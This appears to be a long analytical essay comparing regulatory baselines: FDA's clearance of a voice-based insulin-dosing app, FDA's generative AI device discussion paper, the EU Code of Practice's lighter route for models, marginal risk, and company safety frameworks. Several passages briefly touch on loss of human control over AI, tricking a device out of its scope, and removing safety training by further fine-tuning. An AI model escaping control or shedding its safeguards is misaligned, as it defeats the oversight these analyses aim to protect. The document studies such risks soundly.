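FDA's summary has "Not applicable" under both "Non-Clinical Performance" and "Clinical Studies", but this doesn't mean the app was untested. The form seems to be designed for laboratory instruments, and the same page describes software documentation and usability studies. UpDoc's summary lists software, cybersecurity and usability tests and states that "no clinical testing was performed".

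The usability studies involved clinicians who treat diabetes and adults with type 2 diabetes who varied in their experience with technology and in how well they managed their condition. FDA concluded that users could perform all critical tasks associated with the "modified device features" without errors that would endanger patients. Those tasks may well have included speaking a reading aloud, but the summary doesn't list the tasks or give the number of participants or errors.

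Usability studies mainly look for mistakes that people make with a device, such as pressing the wrong button. They can also reveal that the app mishears patients, but only if it does so fairly often. If 30 patients each spoke ten readings, an app that mishears one reading in 200 would still have a 22% chance of getting all 300 right. Rare but dangerous replies would be even harder to find this way.

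FDA set an exact standard for any new data source that UpDoc might add later. Under the change control plan, imported values must match manually entered ones with "zero tolerance for deviation". The summary gives no equivalent figure for how accurately the cleared version records speech.

### The Stanford trial

The best evidence for the general idea predates UpDoc. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (2023), Nayak, Vakili and other Stanford doctors report a randomised trial of insulin titration by voice. Sharif Vakili is now UpDoc's chief executive. The trial, at four Stanford clinics in 2021 and 2022, followed 32 adults with type 2 diabetes for eight weeks. Half received an Amazon smart speaker with a program that asked for their readings each day and told them what dose to take. The other half had their usual care and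 a speaker that only reminded them to fill in a log.

| | Voice program (16 patients) | Usual care (16 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Average dose adjustments | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Reached blood sugar goal | 13 (81%) | 4 (25%) |
| Average change in fasting blood sugar | Down 45.9 mg/dL | Up 23.0 mg/dL |
| Insulin doses taken, by patients' logs | 83% | 50% |
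| Episodes of mild low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |
| Episodes of severe low blood sugar | 0 | 0 |

The difference in blood sugar is large, plausibly because the program adjusted doses more than four times as often. The trial is much too small to establish safety. With no severe episodes among 16 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the share of patients who would have one within eight weeks runs from 0 to 21%. Patients reported most of the data themselves, and blood sugar got worse under usual care, which may exaggerate the benefit. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that the trial also can't separate the effect of the voice from that of frequent adjustments, because it didn't include another app with similar dosing software.

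The program was "rules based and deterministic" and ran on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. UpDoc's announcement, republished by its investor Cathay Innovation as *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Clinical AI Platform Built for Real-Time Patient Care* (2026), presents the platform as following this "landmark clinical trial". DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) cites the trial's results as findings about "the technology", but notes that the company was founded three months after the trial ended. FDA's summary does not cite the trial. The results are evidence for adjusting insulin at home by a doctor's rule, and some evidence that patients will talk to a machine every day, but they are not evidence of how safely a large language model holds that conversation.

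The trial used a more informative baseline than the clearance did. For a patient considering UpDoc, the alternative is more likely to be occasional clinic visits than d-Nav. Compared with occasional clinic visits, an app that sometimes mishears a number could still do much more good than harm.

### Containment or a gap in the comparison

Supporters of the clearance consider it sound engineering. Nixon Law Group, a law firm cited by DHInsights, calls it a possible "regulatory blueprint" because the conversation is separate from the part that makes clinical decisions. Innolitics advises other makers to do the same by turning free conversation into structured data, checking the data, and letting fixed rules act on it. The separation limits the damage from a single mistake. If a patient takes 30 units and the app misrecords her readings, the default limit caps the next increase at 6 units, whereas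 a model that chose doses freely could suggest 300.

The objection is that limiting the size of each error doesn't show how often errors occur, and d-Nav provides no evidence about the conversation. The app's answer to a patient who asks about something outside her plan seems to raise a different question of safety, as heat did for the embryo laser. FDA could reply that voice and chat are only other ways to enter data. That is fair when a patient reports a glucose reading of 115 but less convincing when she asks about chest pain.

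Both sides have a point because they are talking about different parts of the app. Keeping the model away from the dose is a good reason not to demand a new trial of insulin arithmetic, but it doesn't remove the need for separate evidence on the conversation. Some of that evidence would be easy to collect. UpDoc could record several thousand spoken readings from patients with different accents and compare what the app stored with what the glucose meter showed. This test needs no predicate because the meter provides the reference standard. The app's replies are harder to score because clinicians would have to judge them, a problem FDA addressed in a 2026 discussion paper. UpDoc may have done both kinds of test, but no results are public.

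The gap matters more for later devices, since UpDoc's app can now serve as a predicate itself. If the next maker's device also talks to patients, that will no longer count as a difference from its predicate. Steptoe expects companies to hand the model "a little more of the decision with each new product". Innolitics thinks open-ended diagnosis or a free choice of treatment would probably raise different safety questions and might need a De Novo request, which would end the chain of predicates. In September, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, had selected it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system. To clear such a system against the current app, FDA would have to accept that carrying out a doctor's plan and acting autonomously are the same intended use.

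## The US proposal to test generative AI devices as clinicians are tested

UpDoc's app had a predicate for its insulin calculations but not for its conversations. On August 18, 2026, eight months after clearing the app, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it might test devices like UpDoc's. The paper covers devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content resembling the data they learned from.

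A patient can say anything to a generative AI device, and its replies can vary as widely. An ordinary software test checks the output for each input on a list. In a passage that DHInsights quotes, FDA doubts that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" will work here. Medical schools similarly can't test a student on every patient she might meet. They examine a sample of her knowledge and behavior, hospitals supervise her early work, and licensing bodies reassess her later. FDA is considering a similar sequence for devices, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical conditions and then monitoring in use.

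FDA presents the paper as a request for feedback. It is not guidance or policy, and it leaves open whether the agency already has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

### The risk grid

FDA would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts. It starts with information that doesn't point to any action, such as a risk score for heart disease. Next come advice to do something, action under a clinician's supervision, and action with no supervision. The other axis is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of FDA's examples:

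| What the device does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain; how to adjust insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A maker can't lower a device's position by adding "talk to your doctor" to its advice. The position can also depend on the user. According to the law firm WSGR, the same output may carry a different risk for a patient than for a professional, or for a generalist than for a specialist. FDA would also judge whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into instructions for the patient.

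The grid would help determine how much evidence FDA expects, but not how safe the device has to be. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) likens it to the international standard for device risk management, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. But a device's independence is only a rough guide to probability. A device that acts alone and errs once in 10,000 cases may do less harm than a supervised one that errs once in 20, if the supervisor usually accepts its output. Neither axis includes an error rate or a baseline.

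Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA hasn't explained what evidence it would expect in each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to device classes I to III. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) complains that makers and reviewers have no consistent way to place a device in the grid. It also warns that a small difference in placement could bring much heavier requirements, so makers would design around the boundaries instead of the risk. The 510(k) test already has such a boundary in its rule about different questions of safety.

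### The ten benchmark elements

Benchmarks, in FDA's sense, are reusable tests that a maker can run in large numbers without patients. The maker would run them on the finished device, because the foundation model inside it may behave differently once the maker has added instructions, safeguards and an interface. FDA lists ten elements, and the choice for each device would depend on its intended use and risk:

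| Group | Element | What the tests look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing danger | Whether the device sends people to urgent care when they need it, and only then |
| Safety | Staying in scope | Whether users can trick or pressure it into other tasks, and whether it refuses too much |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence on disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
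| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Good follow-up questions, and no rush to a diagnosis |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Doses by weight, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, no coercion |
| Generalizability | Reliability | Same case repeated or reworded, long conversations |
| Generalizability | Subgroups | Accents, dialects, literacy, demographic groups |
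| Agentic devices only | Acting in several steps | Noticing when a tool fails, asking a human before irreversible actions |

Makers would fix their methods and acceptance criteria in advance. Any grader, including a language model, would have to be independent of both the maker and the developer of the foundation model. Somebody would still have to check a language model's marks against those of clinicians, because an independent grader can be inaccurate.

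A medical exam can test a sample of topics because a student who can answer hard questions about kidney disease can nearly always answer easy ones. A language model may answer a hard question and then fail an easy one with unusual wording, so its good score is weaker evidence than a student's of how it would do on untested questions. FDA's reliability tests address part of this problem by rewording the same case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce would drop the idea of general "competency" and test the specific tasks in a device's intended use, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. This may not differ much from FDA's approach, because FDA would also choose elements to suit the intended use.

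### Clinical confirmation

Benchmarks can't show how a device performs with real patients in a working clinic, so FDA would add a second stage. Its five approaches, roughly from least to most rigorous, are

- retrospective evaluation, which runs the device on inputs from past patients;
- shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a clinic but its outputs don't reach the people giving care;
- standardized patients, who are actors trained to present a case;
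- clinician adjudication, in which clinicians judge the device's work on real cases; and
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial.

The first two methods are limited for a device that converses. If the device is tested on a past patient's record and asks whether the pain spreads to her arm, the record may not contain an answer. An actor playing the patient can answer, but can't show whether a real patient would follow the advice. Only a prospective study shows what people do with the device and whether they are better off.

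FDA wouldn't require such a study for every device. In a passage that Innolitics quotes, it concedes that these designs "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints", and it asks how large the samples should be. The sample size can't be settled until someone decides what baseline the device has to beat.

### A panel, a median clinician or a team

Many of these devices answer questions that have no single correct answer. FDA suggests comparing their answers with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, which would represent the standard of care, or with "a median clinician in practice". It also notes that some devices should be evaluated together with the clinician using them.

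An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this choice. An app talks with people who have worrying symptoms and tells each of them whether to go to an emergency department. Testers know from later medical records which of them had an emergency. The app misses 6% of the emergencies and sends 23% of the other people to hospital needlessly. FDA wants to count both errors. Suppose the regulator allows 2 points more missed emergencies than the baseline and 5 points more needless visits:

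| Baseline | Its missed emergencies | Its needless visits | Limits for the app | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of emergency doctors | 3% | 10% | 5% and 15% | Fails on both |
| Median clinician | 9% | 20% | 11% and 25% | Passes |
| Patients deciding alone | 25% | 12% | 27% and 17% | Fails on needless visits |

The panel is the strictest baseline for missed emergencies, partly because its members can confer and take their time. Few patients get that kind of attention, so requiring an app to match the panel could keep out one that is better than the care most patients receive. The median clinician is closer to ordinary care. But about half of clinicians do better than the median, and their patients would get worse care if they switched to an app that only matches it. Clinicians also make different mistakes, whereas every copy of an app may make the same one, and a patient who consults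 it twice doesn't get an independent second opinion.

Someone also has to decide which clinicians the median is taken from. For this app, they could be telephone-line nurses, family doctors or emergency specialists. If the maker chooses the group, it has much the same influence over the baseline as a maker that picks its own predicate.

Another problem arises if testers have no later outcome to check against and treat the panel's consensus as the correct answer. The panel's error rate is then zero by definition, which lowers the limit for missed emergencies from 5% to 2%.

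A baseline of current practice can also change over time. As clinicians come to rely on AI, the "median clinician in practice" will increasingly be a clinician with an AI system. The standard for new devices would rise if her results improve, but it would fall if she loses skill through lack of practice and the systems don't make up for it. A regulator could guard against that decline by keeping a fixed set of test cases and the original clinicians' results on them.

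### When the clinician and the device work together

The team's results don't follow from the app's accuracy. Suppose the app now advises a median clinician, who makes the final decision, and that the two make their mistakes independently. The team's errors depend on what she does when they disagree:

| Her rule | Missed emergencies | Needless visits |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the app | 9% | 20% |
| Always follow the app | 6% | 23% |
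| Send the patient if either of them is worried | 0.5% | 38% |
| Send the patient only if both are worried | 14% | 5% |

With the clinician alone as the baseline, the limits are again 11% and 25%. The app passes if she always follows it, but the team fails under the last two rules, once for needless visits and once for missed emergencies. The effects would probably be smaller in real teams, because cases that are hard for the app are often hard for the clinician too, and a sensible clinician would overrule the app selectively. But a tester would have to watch clinicians use the app to measure the effects.

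Judging a device and its doctor as a team also affects who is responsible when the team fails. If FDA authorized a device because doctors correct most of its mistakes, its maker could blame a doctor who missed one. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups have lobbied FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. That is true of the software itself, but a company can't tell from testing the software alone how a tired doctor will respond to it.

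### When no clinician does the task

Suppose a device reads all of a patient's messages, glucose readings, sleep data and medical records every night and writes her advice for the next day. No clinician does this, so the regulator can't measure how well the median clinician does it. A panel of doctors could still grade a sample of the advice, because doctors can often judge a plan that they would never have had time to write. The panel's grades would provide a reference standard for estimating how often the advice is wrong, but the regulator would still have to decide what error rate to accept because the grades don't provide a baseline.

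If the device relies on patterns that no doctor can see, as some programs that read heart tracings do, a panel can't grade it reliably either. The tester then has to wait for outcomes or run a trial. WSGR reports that FDA asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would otherwise get, such as a doctor's unaided judgement, a delayed appointment with a specialist, or nothing. This baseline exists for any task, however new, because it depends only on what would happen to patients without the device, but it can be very low when they would otherwise get no care.

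Several of FDA's ten elements don't need a clinician as a baseline. A reliability test compares the device with itself, checking whether it gives the same advice each time it is given the same case. To be 95% confident that a device gives a dangerous answer to a certain question less than once in 1,000 times, a tester needs about 3,000 runs with no dangerous answers. A computer can easily do that many runs, which would be impossible with actors. A subgroup test compares the device's results for one accent or age group with its results for another.

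A device's intended use determines whether it has gone out of scope. An insulin app shouldn't treat a rash, whether or not doctors sometimes stray from their specialties. Dose calculations and unit conversions have right answers. Testers can mostly check whether a device recognizes danger against a set standard too, since guidelines already list symptoms that need urgent care and can be turned into test cases. Borderline symptoms, empathy, good follow-up questions and disputed evidence are harder to assess. Clinicians have to judge these, and their own performance helps show what is achievable.

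### Where the acceptance criteria come from

Even a test without a human baseline needs a pass mark. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, objected in a blog post on September 3 that FDA doesn't discuss how makers should set one. Normally a maker first writes down what the device must do and derives its acceptance criteria from that. FDA doesn't explain how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary and which may keep changing. Lenz thinks this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or test methods.

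FDA offers part of an answer. It wants graders to use clinical guidelines or expert-validated criteria, and a median clinician's performance would provide a number to aim for. But FDA gives no margin for its suggested comparators, and its list of elements sets no limit on out-of-scope replies or inconsistent answers. If makers set these figures themselves, they may choose ones that their devices will meet, which is a risk with any performance goal.

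FDA is also considering shared benchmarks, which Innolitics likes because reviewers could compare scores across devices. A common exam would stop makers from writing easy tests for themselves. But it wouldn't set the pass mark, and reviewers might end up using the score of the last device they authorized. That would bring back comparison with an earlier device and the possibility of drift. FDA also recognizes that public tests can lose their value if the answers get into a model's training data.

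### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if its maker monitors it more closely after sale. WSGR describes three monitoring methods. The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changes. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations. Software could check for drift, such as a change in the patients or in the quality of the answers. FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring and, if so, how to evaluate those systems.

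Innolitics argues strongly for this trade, which it proposed to an FDA advisory committee in 2024. A study before sale tests one version of a device on one group of patients, and its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring lasts as long as the device is in use and can find failures nobody predicted. Innolitics helps companies develop such devices and get them cleared, so it has a commercial interest in a cheaper route. But the recall studies support part of its case, because even trials good enough for premarket approval missed many faults already in the design. Software is also easier to withdraw than a hip implant, which stays in the patient after a recall.

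But monitoring finds harm only after patients have suffered it, and only if someone can measure that harm. If the app tells a man with a heart attack to rest and he dies at home, its log will contain only an ordinary conversation. A reviewer may notice that the advice was bad, but repeated benchmarks won't reveal the death. To find it, the maker would need to link conversations to hospital and death records.

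Reviewing a small sample of conversations can also miss rare harms. Suppose an app has 100,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 2,000, or 50 times a month. Clinicians who review 200 random conversations a month will see a dangerous one about every ten months, and around 500 will have occurred in that time. Reviewing more of the conversations that mention chest pain or suicide would help, provided the maker knows which topics to look for.

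Accepting weaker evidence before sale in return for later monitoring also makes that monitoring less able to detect a decline, because FDA would use the results from before sale as the baseline. If the app missed 12 of 200 emergencies in its first test, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 3% to 10%. If it missed 3 of 50, the interval runs from about 1% to 17%. A miss rate of 12% a year later would be a clear warning in the first case, but in the second the app might have been that bad all along. Cheap automated benchmarks can reduce this uncertainty for the things they test, but not for what patients do with the advice.

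Finally, someone has to be able to stop the device when it crosses a threshold chosen before money is at stake. FDA can already order some recalls, but it isn't clear that a poor score on a repeated benchmark would justify one. Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers. Current quality rules require a maker to verify a device again when the maker changes its design, but a generative device's performance may drift without a design change. The company that supplies the foundation model may also change it. FDA suggests that these suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, including commitments to give notice of updates, but acknowledges they have little incentive to disclose much.

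FDA's guidance on premarket approval and De Novo requests already allows this kind of trade, letting data collected after sale settle remaining questions about effectiveness. In Lenz's experience, however, the agency has been reluctant to rely on such data. When it released the discussion paper, FDA did not announce a pilot to test the trade on a few devices.

### The comments and what comes next

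FDA had received a lot of conflicting advice by the time comments closed on October 19. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, providers and device firms among the commenters.

One dispute is about devices that patients use on their own. FDA may want tighter controls on these because patients are less able to spot errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to treating a device as riskier just because its user is a patient, and wants FDA to consider what happens between the output and any treatment. The Chamber's argument is reasonable for an app that prepares a patient for her next appointment, since a doctor will see the result. It doesn't help the makers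 of an app that advises a patient on her own, because no one will check the answer before she acts on it.

Industry is also divided on monitoring. Innolitics wants more of it in exchange for lighter testing before sale. MedTech Dive reports that the trade association AdvaMed, apparently responding to an earlier FDA request, warned against "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" for monitoring AI devices. The two positions are compatible only if monitoring replaces other evidence rather than adding to it.

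FDA intends to use the feedback for future guidance, which Covington thinks could take months or years. FDA took years to issue its main guidance after a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, but it authorized the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress had legislated for them. If the agency again proceeds case by case, its first authorizations of generative devices may set the pass marks for later ones before it publishes any.

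## General-purpose AI models compared with earlier models

A medical device has an intended use, so a regulator at least knows which task to compare. The developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can't list everything people will do with it. The European Union's AI Act regulates the most advanced of these models directly, whatever products companies build on them. In 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to comply with the Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most serious dangers. The drafters expected this chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

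A developer that signs the code has to assess a model fully before putting it on the market. It must always consider four "systemic" risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, mass manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. It estimates each risk, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and adds safeguards if it isn't. Because a new model may be only a cheaper or slightly altered version of one that has already been through this process, the code has a lighter route for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model.

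### The EU's lighter route

A model must meet three conditions to serve as a reference. First, either it was on the market before the Commission published the chapter, or its developer has completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. Second, the developer of the new model must know the reference well, including its design, capabilities and safeguards. Developers automatically meet this condition for their own models, and they meet it for another company's model if they have all the information a full assessment would need, including the parameters (the numbers the model learned in training). Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference's risks are unacceptable.

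The developer then compares the two models on one risk at a time. It must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. On short, state-of-the-art benchmarks, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, both in general ability and in the abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard a small increase that doesn't materially raise the risk. It must also not know of any difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to make the new model materially riskier. If it is uncertain, it must allow a wide enough safety margin.

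A model that passes is exempt from several duties:

| Duty | Ordinary model | "Similarly safe or safer" model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outside experts | Required, unless the developer searches and finds nobody qualified | Not required |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required | Not required |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months | Required for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model passes on every identified risk |
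| Public summary of the report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

The developer must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks, report serious incidents and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

A lower score is better in this comparison, whereas a device that reads scans must score high to pass. The code treats capability as a source of danger, which makes sense for weapons and cyberattacks. But a less capable model can still be less reliable or easier to trick. The developer must consider such differences only if it knows about them, and the code no longer requires the outside evaluators who might have discovered them.

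A model with a dangerous capability that no earlier model had should fail the comparison, because it creates a new way to cause harm. It then needs the full assessment, which doesn't depend on comparison with another model. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and justifies why a model in a given tier is acceptable. The code doesn't set the tiers, so developers have the same freedom as device makers who choose their own performance goals.

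### Whether an accepted model can become a reference

The chapter doesn't specify whether a model that took the lighter route can serve as the reference for the next one, but the wording implies that it can't. A model released after the chapter qualifies as a reference only if it has completed the full assessment. That assessment includes evaluation by outside experts, which a model on the lighter route skips.

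A model that used the exemption has not completed the full assessment. If its reference model loses its status, the chapter gives the developer six months to find another or to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which implies that those parts were not completed before. A developer could argue that the exemption is itself one of the rules, so the model has completed everything the rules require. But signatories also agree to interpret the code by its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a chain of lightly checked models would work against that purpose.

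On this reading, the EU comparator stays fixed, whereas in a predicate chain in US device clearance, each device is compared with the one cleared before it. Suppose model A goes through the full assessment and scores 60 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. Model B scores 61, and its developer treats the increase as minor. If model C scores 62, the developer must compare it with A and explain a gap of two points. By the tenth such step, the gap would be ten points, which is hard to call minor. In a predicate chain, each model would be only one point above its comparator.

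The EU code also treats an unsuitable reference differently than FDA does. When Boston Scientific recalled the ProteGen sling, the TVT sling, which FDA had cleared by comparison with it, stayed on sale without a new review. Under the code, the developer of a model that relied on an unsuitable reference would have to redo the comparison or finish the assessment within six months.

The EU repeated one compromise from 1976 by accepting models already on the market as references without an assessment under the code. This is probably less serious than it was for hip implants. An old implant was an easy baseline to match, but a new AI model must be no more capable than its reference, so an old reference becomes harder to match as models improve. Fewer of them will score as low as one from early 2025.

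A separate exemption in the code does have a moving baseline. A developer doesn't have to follow the code's rules on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But each release of a more capable open-weight model extends the exemption to more models, and nobody has to judge the open-weight model safe first.

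### Marginal risk

The argument about theft relies on marginal risk, the risk a system adds beyond what exists without it. In symbols,

marginal risk = R(with the model) − R(without the model)

where R is the expected harm over some period, or the probability of a particular disaster. This resembles the comparison of h(new) with h(base) for medical devices, with an important difference. A new hip replaces another hip, so a patient is exposed to the risks of only one. A new AI model usually joins the models already in use, and an open-weight model stays available even after its developer stops offering it. A regulator therefore has to consider the total as well as the difference.

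How much risk a model adds depends heavily on what "without the model" means. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a world in which nobody uses language models, and estimates the risk in that world from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review. This works for cyberattacks, which long predate language models, but not in the same way for loss of control over an AI system, for which the paper finds no baseline. Without AI that risk is zero, so AI accounts for all of it and there is no historical rate for comparison.

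Testers often compare a new AI model with ordinary web search rather than with earlier models. They give some people the AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well each group does on a dangerous task. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that a comparison with other available language models may be more useful for judging a particular release. Search engines now often use language models to answer queries, so the web-search baseline also changes over time unless testers fix it to a particular date.

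In an example with invented numbers, 10% of novices can plan a dangerous laboratory procedure using web search, 28% using models already released, and 30% using a new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points compared with web search and 2 compared with released models. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the effect of AI as a whole, while the second measures the effect of releasing the new model.

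*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent on whether the baseline includes existing AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the further question of whether a company should count its own earlier models or only its competitors'. It also considers a baseline that includes the models competitors are expected to release. With that baseline, each company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

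### How total risk rises when each release adds little

A rolling comparator allows small losses to add up, as the arithmetic for software updates showed. With general-purpose models, the releases can come from different companies, so none of them needs to have caused much of the increase. The growth is also faster if the limit is a percentage of the current risk. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster was 1% before AI, and every release adds as much risk as the rule allows:

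| Releases | Yearly risk if each may add 0.3 points | Yearly risk if each may add 15% of the current risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 7.0% | 16.4% |

In the last column, the twentieth release alone adds 2.1 points, more than twice the original risk, and still passes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of this exponential growth when existing models are the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But the middle column shows that an absolute limit on each release only slows the growth. A limit measured from the world before AI would stop it. If all models together could add at most 1 point, the fourth release in the middle column would fail.

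The table shows the worst case. Total risk doesn't have to rise with every release, because a model that only matches an existing one may add almost no risk, and defenders can also use AI.

Marginal risk can also look small when several developers are each dangerous. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, an example adapted from a discussion of the forum post *Marginal risk is BS*. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If one developer quits, the chance is still 96%, so each can correctly calculate that it adds only 3.2 percentage points. The three marginal risks add up to less than 10 points, although the combined risk is over 99%. The 3.2-point figure fairly measures how much one developer's withdrawal would help, but it badly misrepresents how safe the industry is. The post objects to marginal risk as an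 institutional concept because it can justify risks that nobody should take.

The same problem affects proposals for lighter rules. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would set the checks on an open-weight model according to how far it is above or below the best closed models. A model above that frontier would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below it would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance. This puts effort where new dangers are most likely to appear, but if the frontier moves quickly, a model "well below" it next year may be more dangerous than one that needs an audit today. The framework also cautions that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm a model will cause, because users can later remove its safety training by training it further.

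### Comparisons in company safety frameworks

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that 13 organisations had published one by October 2025. At least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds beyond competitors' models:

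| Company and version | What it compares with | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival that passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | The safeguards Anthropic requires |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's highly capable model without comparable safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with similar capabilities and weaker security | The recommended level of security |
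| Meta, February 2025 | A world without "this particular model" | Whether the model reaches the critical threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | How dangerous it rates the model's capabilities |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as web search | Whether the model reaches a danger threshold |

Anthropic and OpenAI added their broad clauses later. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. Anthropic adopted the broader version in October 2024. OpenAI's first framework had no such clause.

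Both companies attached conditions. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the rival's release, publicly announce the change, find that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition would still allow OpenAI's safeguards to fall nearly to the rival's level.

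OpenAI's clause was apparently still in force in mid-2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on May 28, explains how the company's practices fit the EU code and a new Californian law. It describes the older *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the clause, as still the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

Companies also compare a model with their own earlier ones, for example to decide when it needs thorough testing. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to companies' safety frameworks, quotes one such criterion, which applies to a model that is "notably more performant" on automated tests, defined as at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods). Whether a model meets the criterion depends on which earlier model it is compared with. If each new model has three times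 the effective compute of the last, none will meet the criterion when compared with its immediate predecessor, even though the second model released after a thorough test will have nine times the effective compute of the model that was tested.

The study also quotes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The earlier wording covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially. The later wording covers only one that "has been used" this way, and measures the acceleration against "historical rates". A company could therefore cross the threshold only after the acceleration had happened. It would also need to choose which years count as historical. If they include recent years in which AI was already speeding up research, the baseline rises along with the acceleration it is supposed to measure.

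### Lowering safeguards because a rival has

The argument for these clauses is that safeguards cost money and inconvenience users, so a company should not maintain them when they no longer protect anyone. If a terrorist can download an equally capable model that answers every question, a refusal by another company's model achieves little. A company that keeps its safeguards anyway may also lose business to a careless one. Biologists sometimes reason similarly that when several laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds less risk than the first laboratory to work with a new virus.

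Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible idea in general but doubt that companies can apply it to competitors. A company would first have to show that the rival's model is as capable as its own, which is hard when developers struggle to measure their own models. It would then have to show that the rival's safeguards are weaker, although companies keep some safeguards secret, and predict the effect on total risk. The company also has a commercial incentive at each step to reach the conclusion that suits it.

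Even with perfect information, the argument applies only to some kinds of harm. For deliberate misuse, it holds only if criminals know about the unprotected model, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing by using both models. But they may not know about an obscure model, and two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either is alone.

For accidents, the argument fails because harm grows with the number of users. Suppose a rival's chatbot has 10 million users and gives dangerous health advice to 1 in 100,000 of them a year, endangering 100 people. A company with 50 million users has better safeguards and endangers 1 in a million, or 50 people. If it lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, it will endanger 500, and the total will rise from 150 to 600 even though its model is no worse than the rival's. Loss of control is similar. If two models each have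 an independent 1% chance of causing it, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

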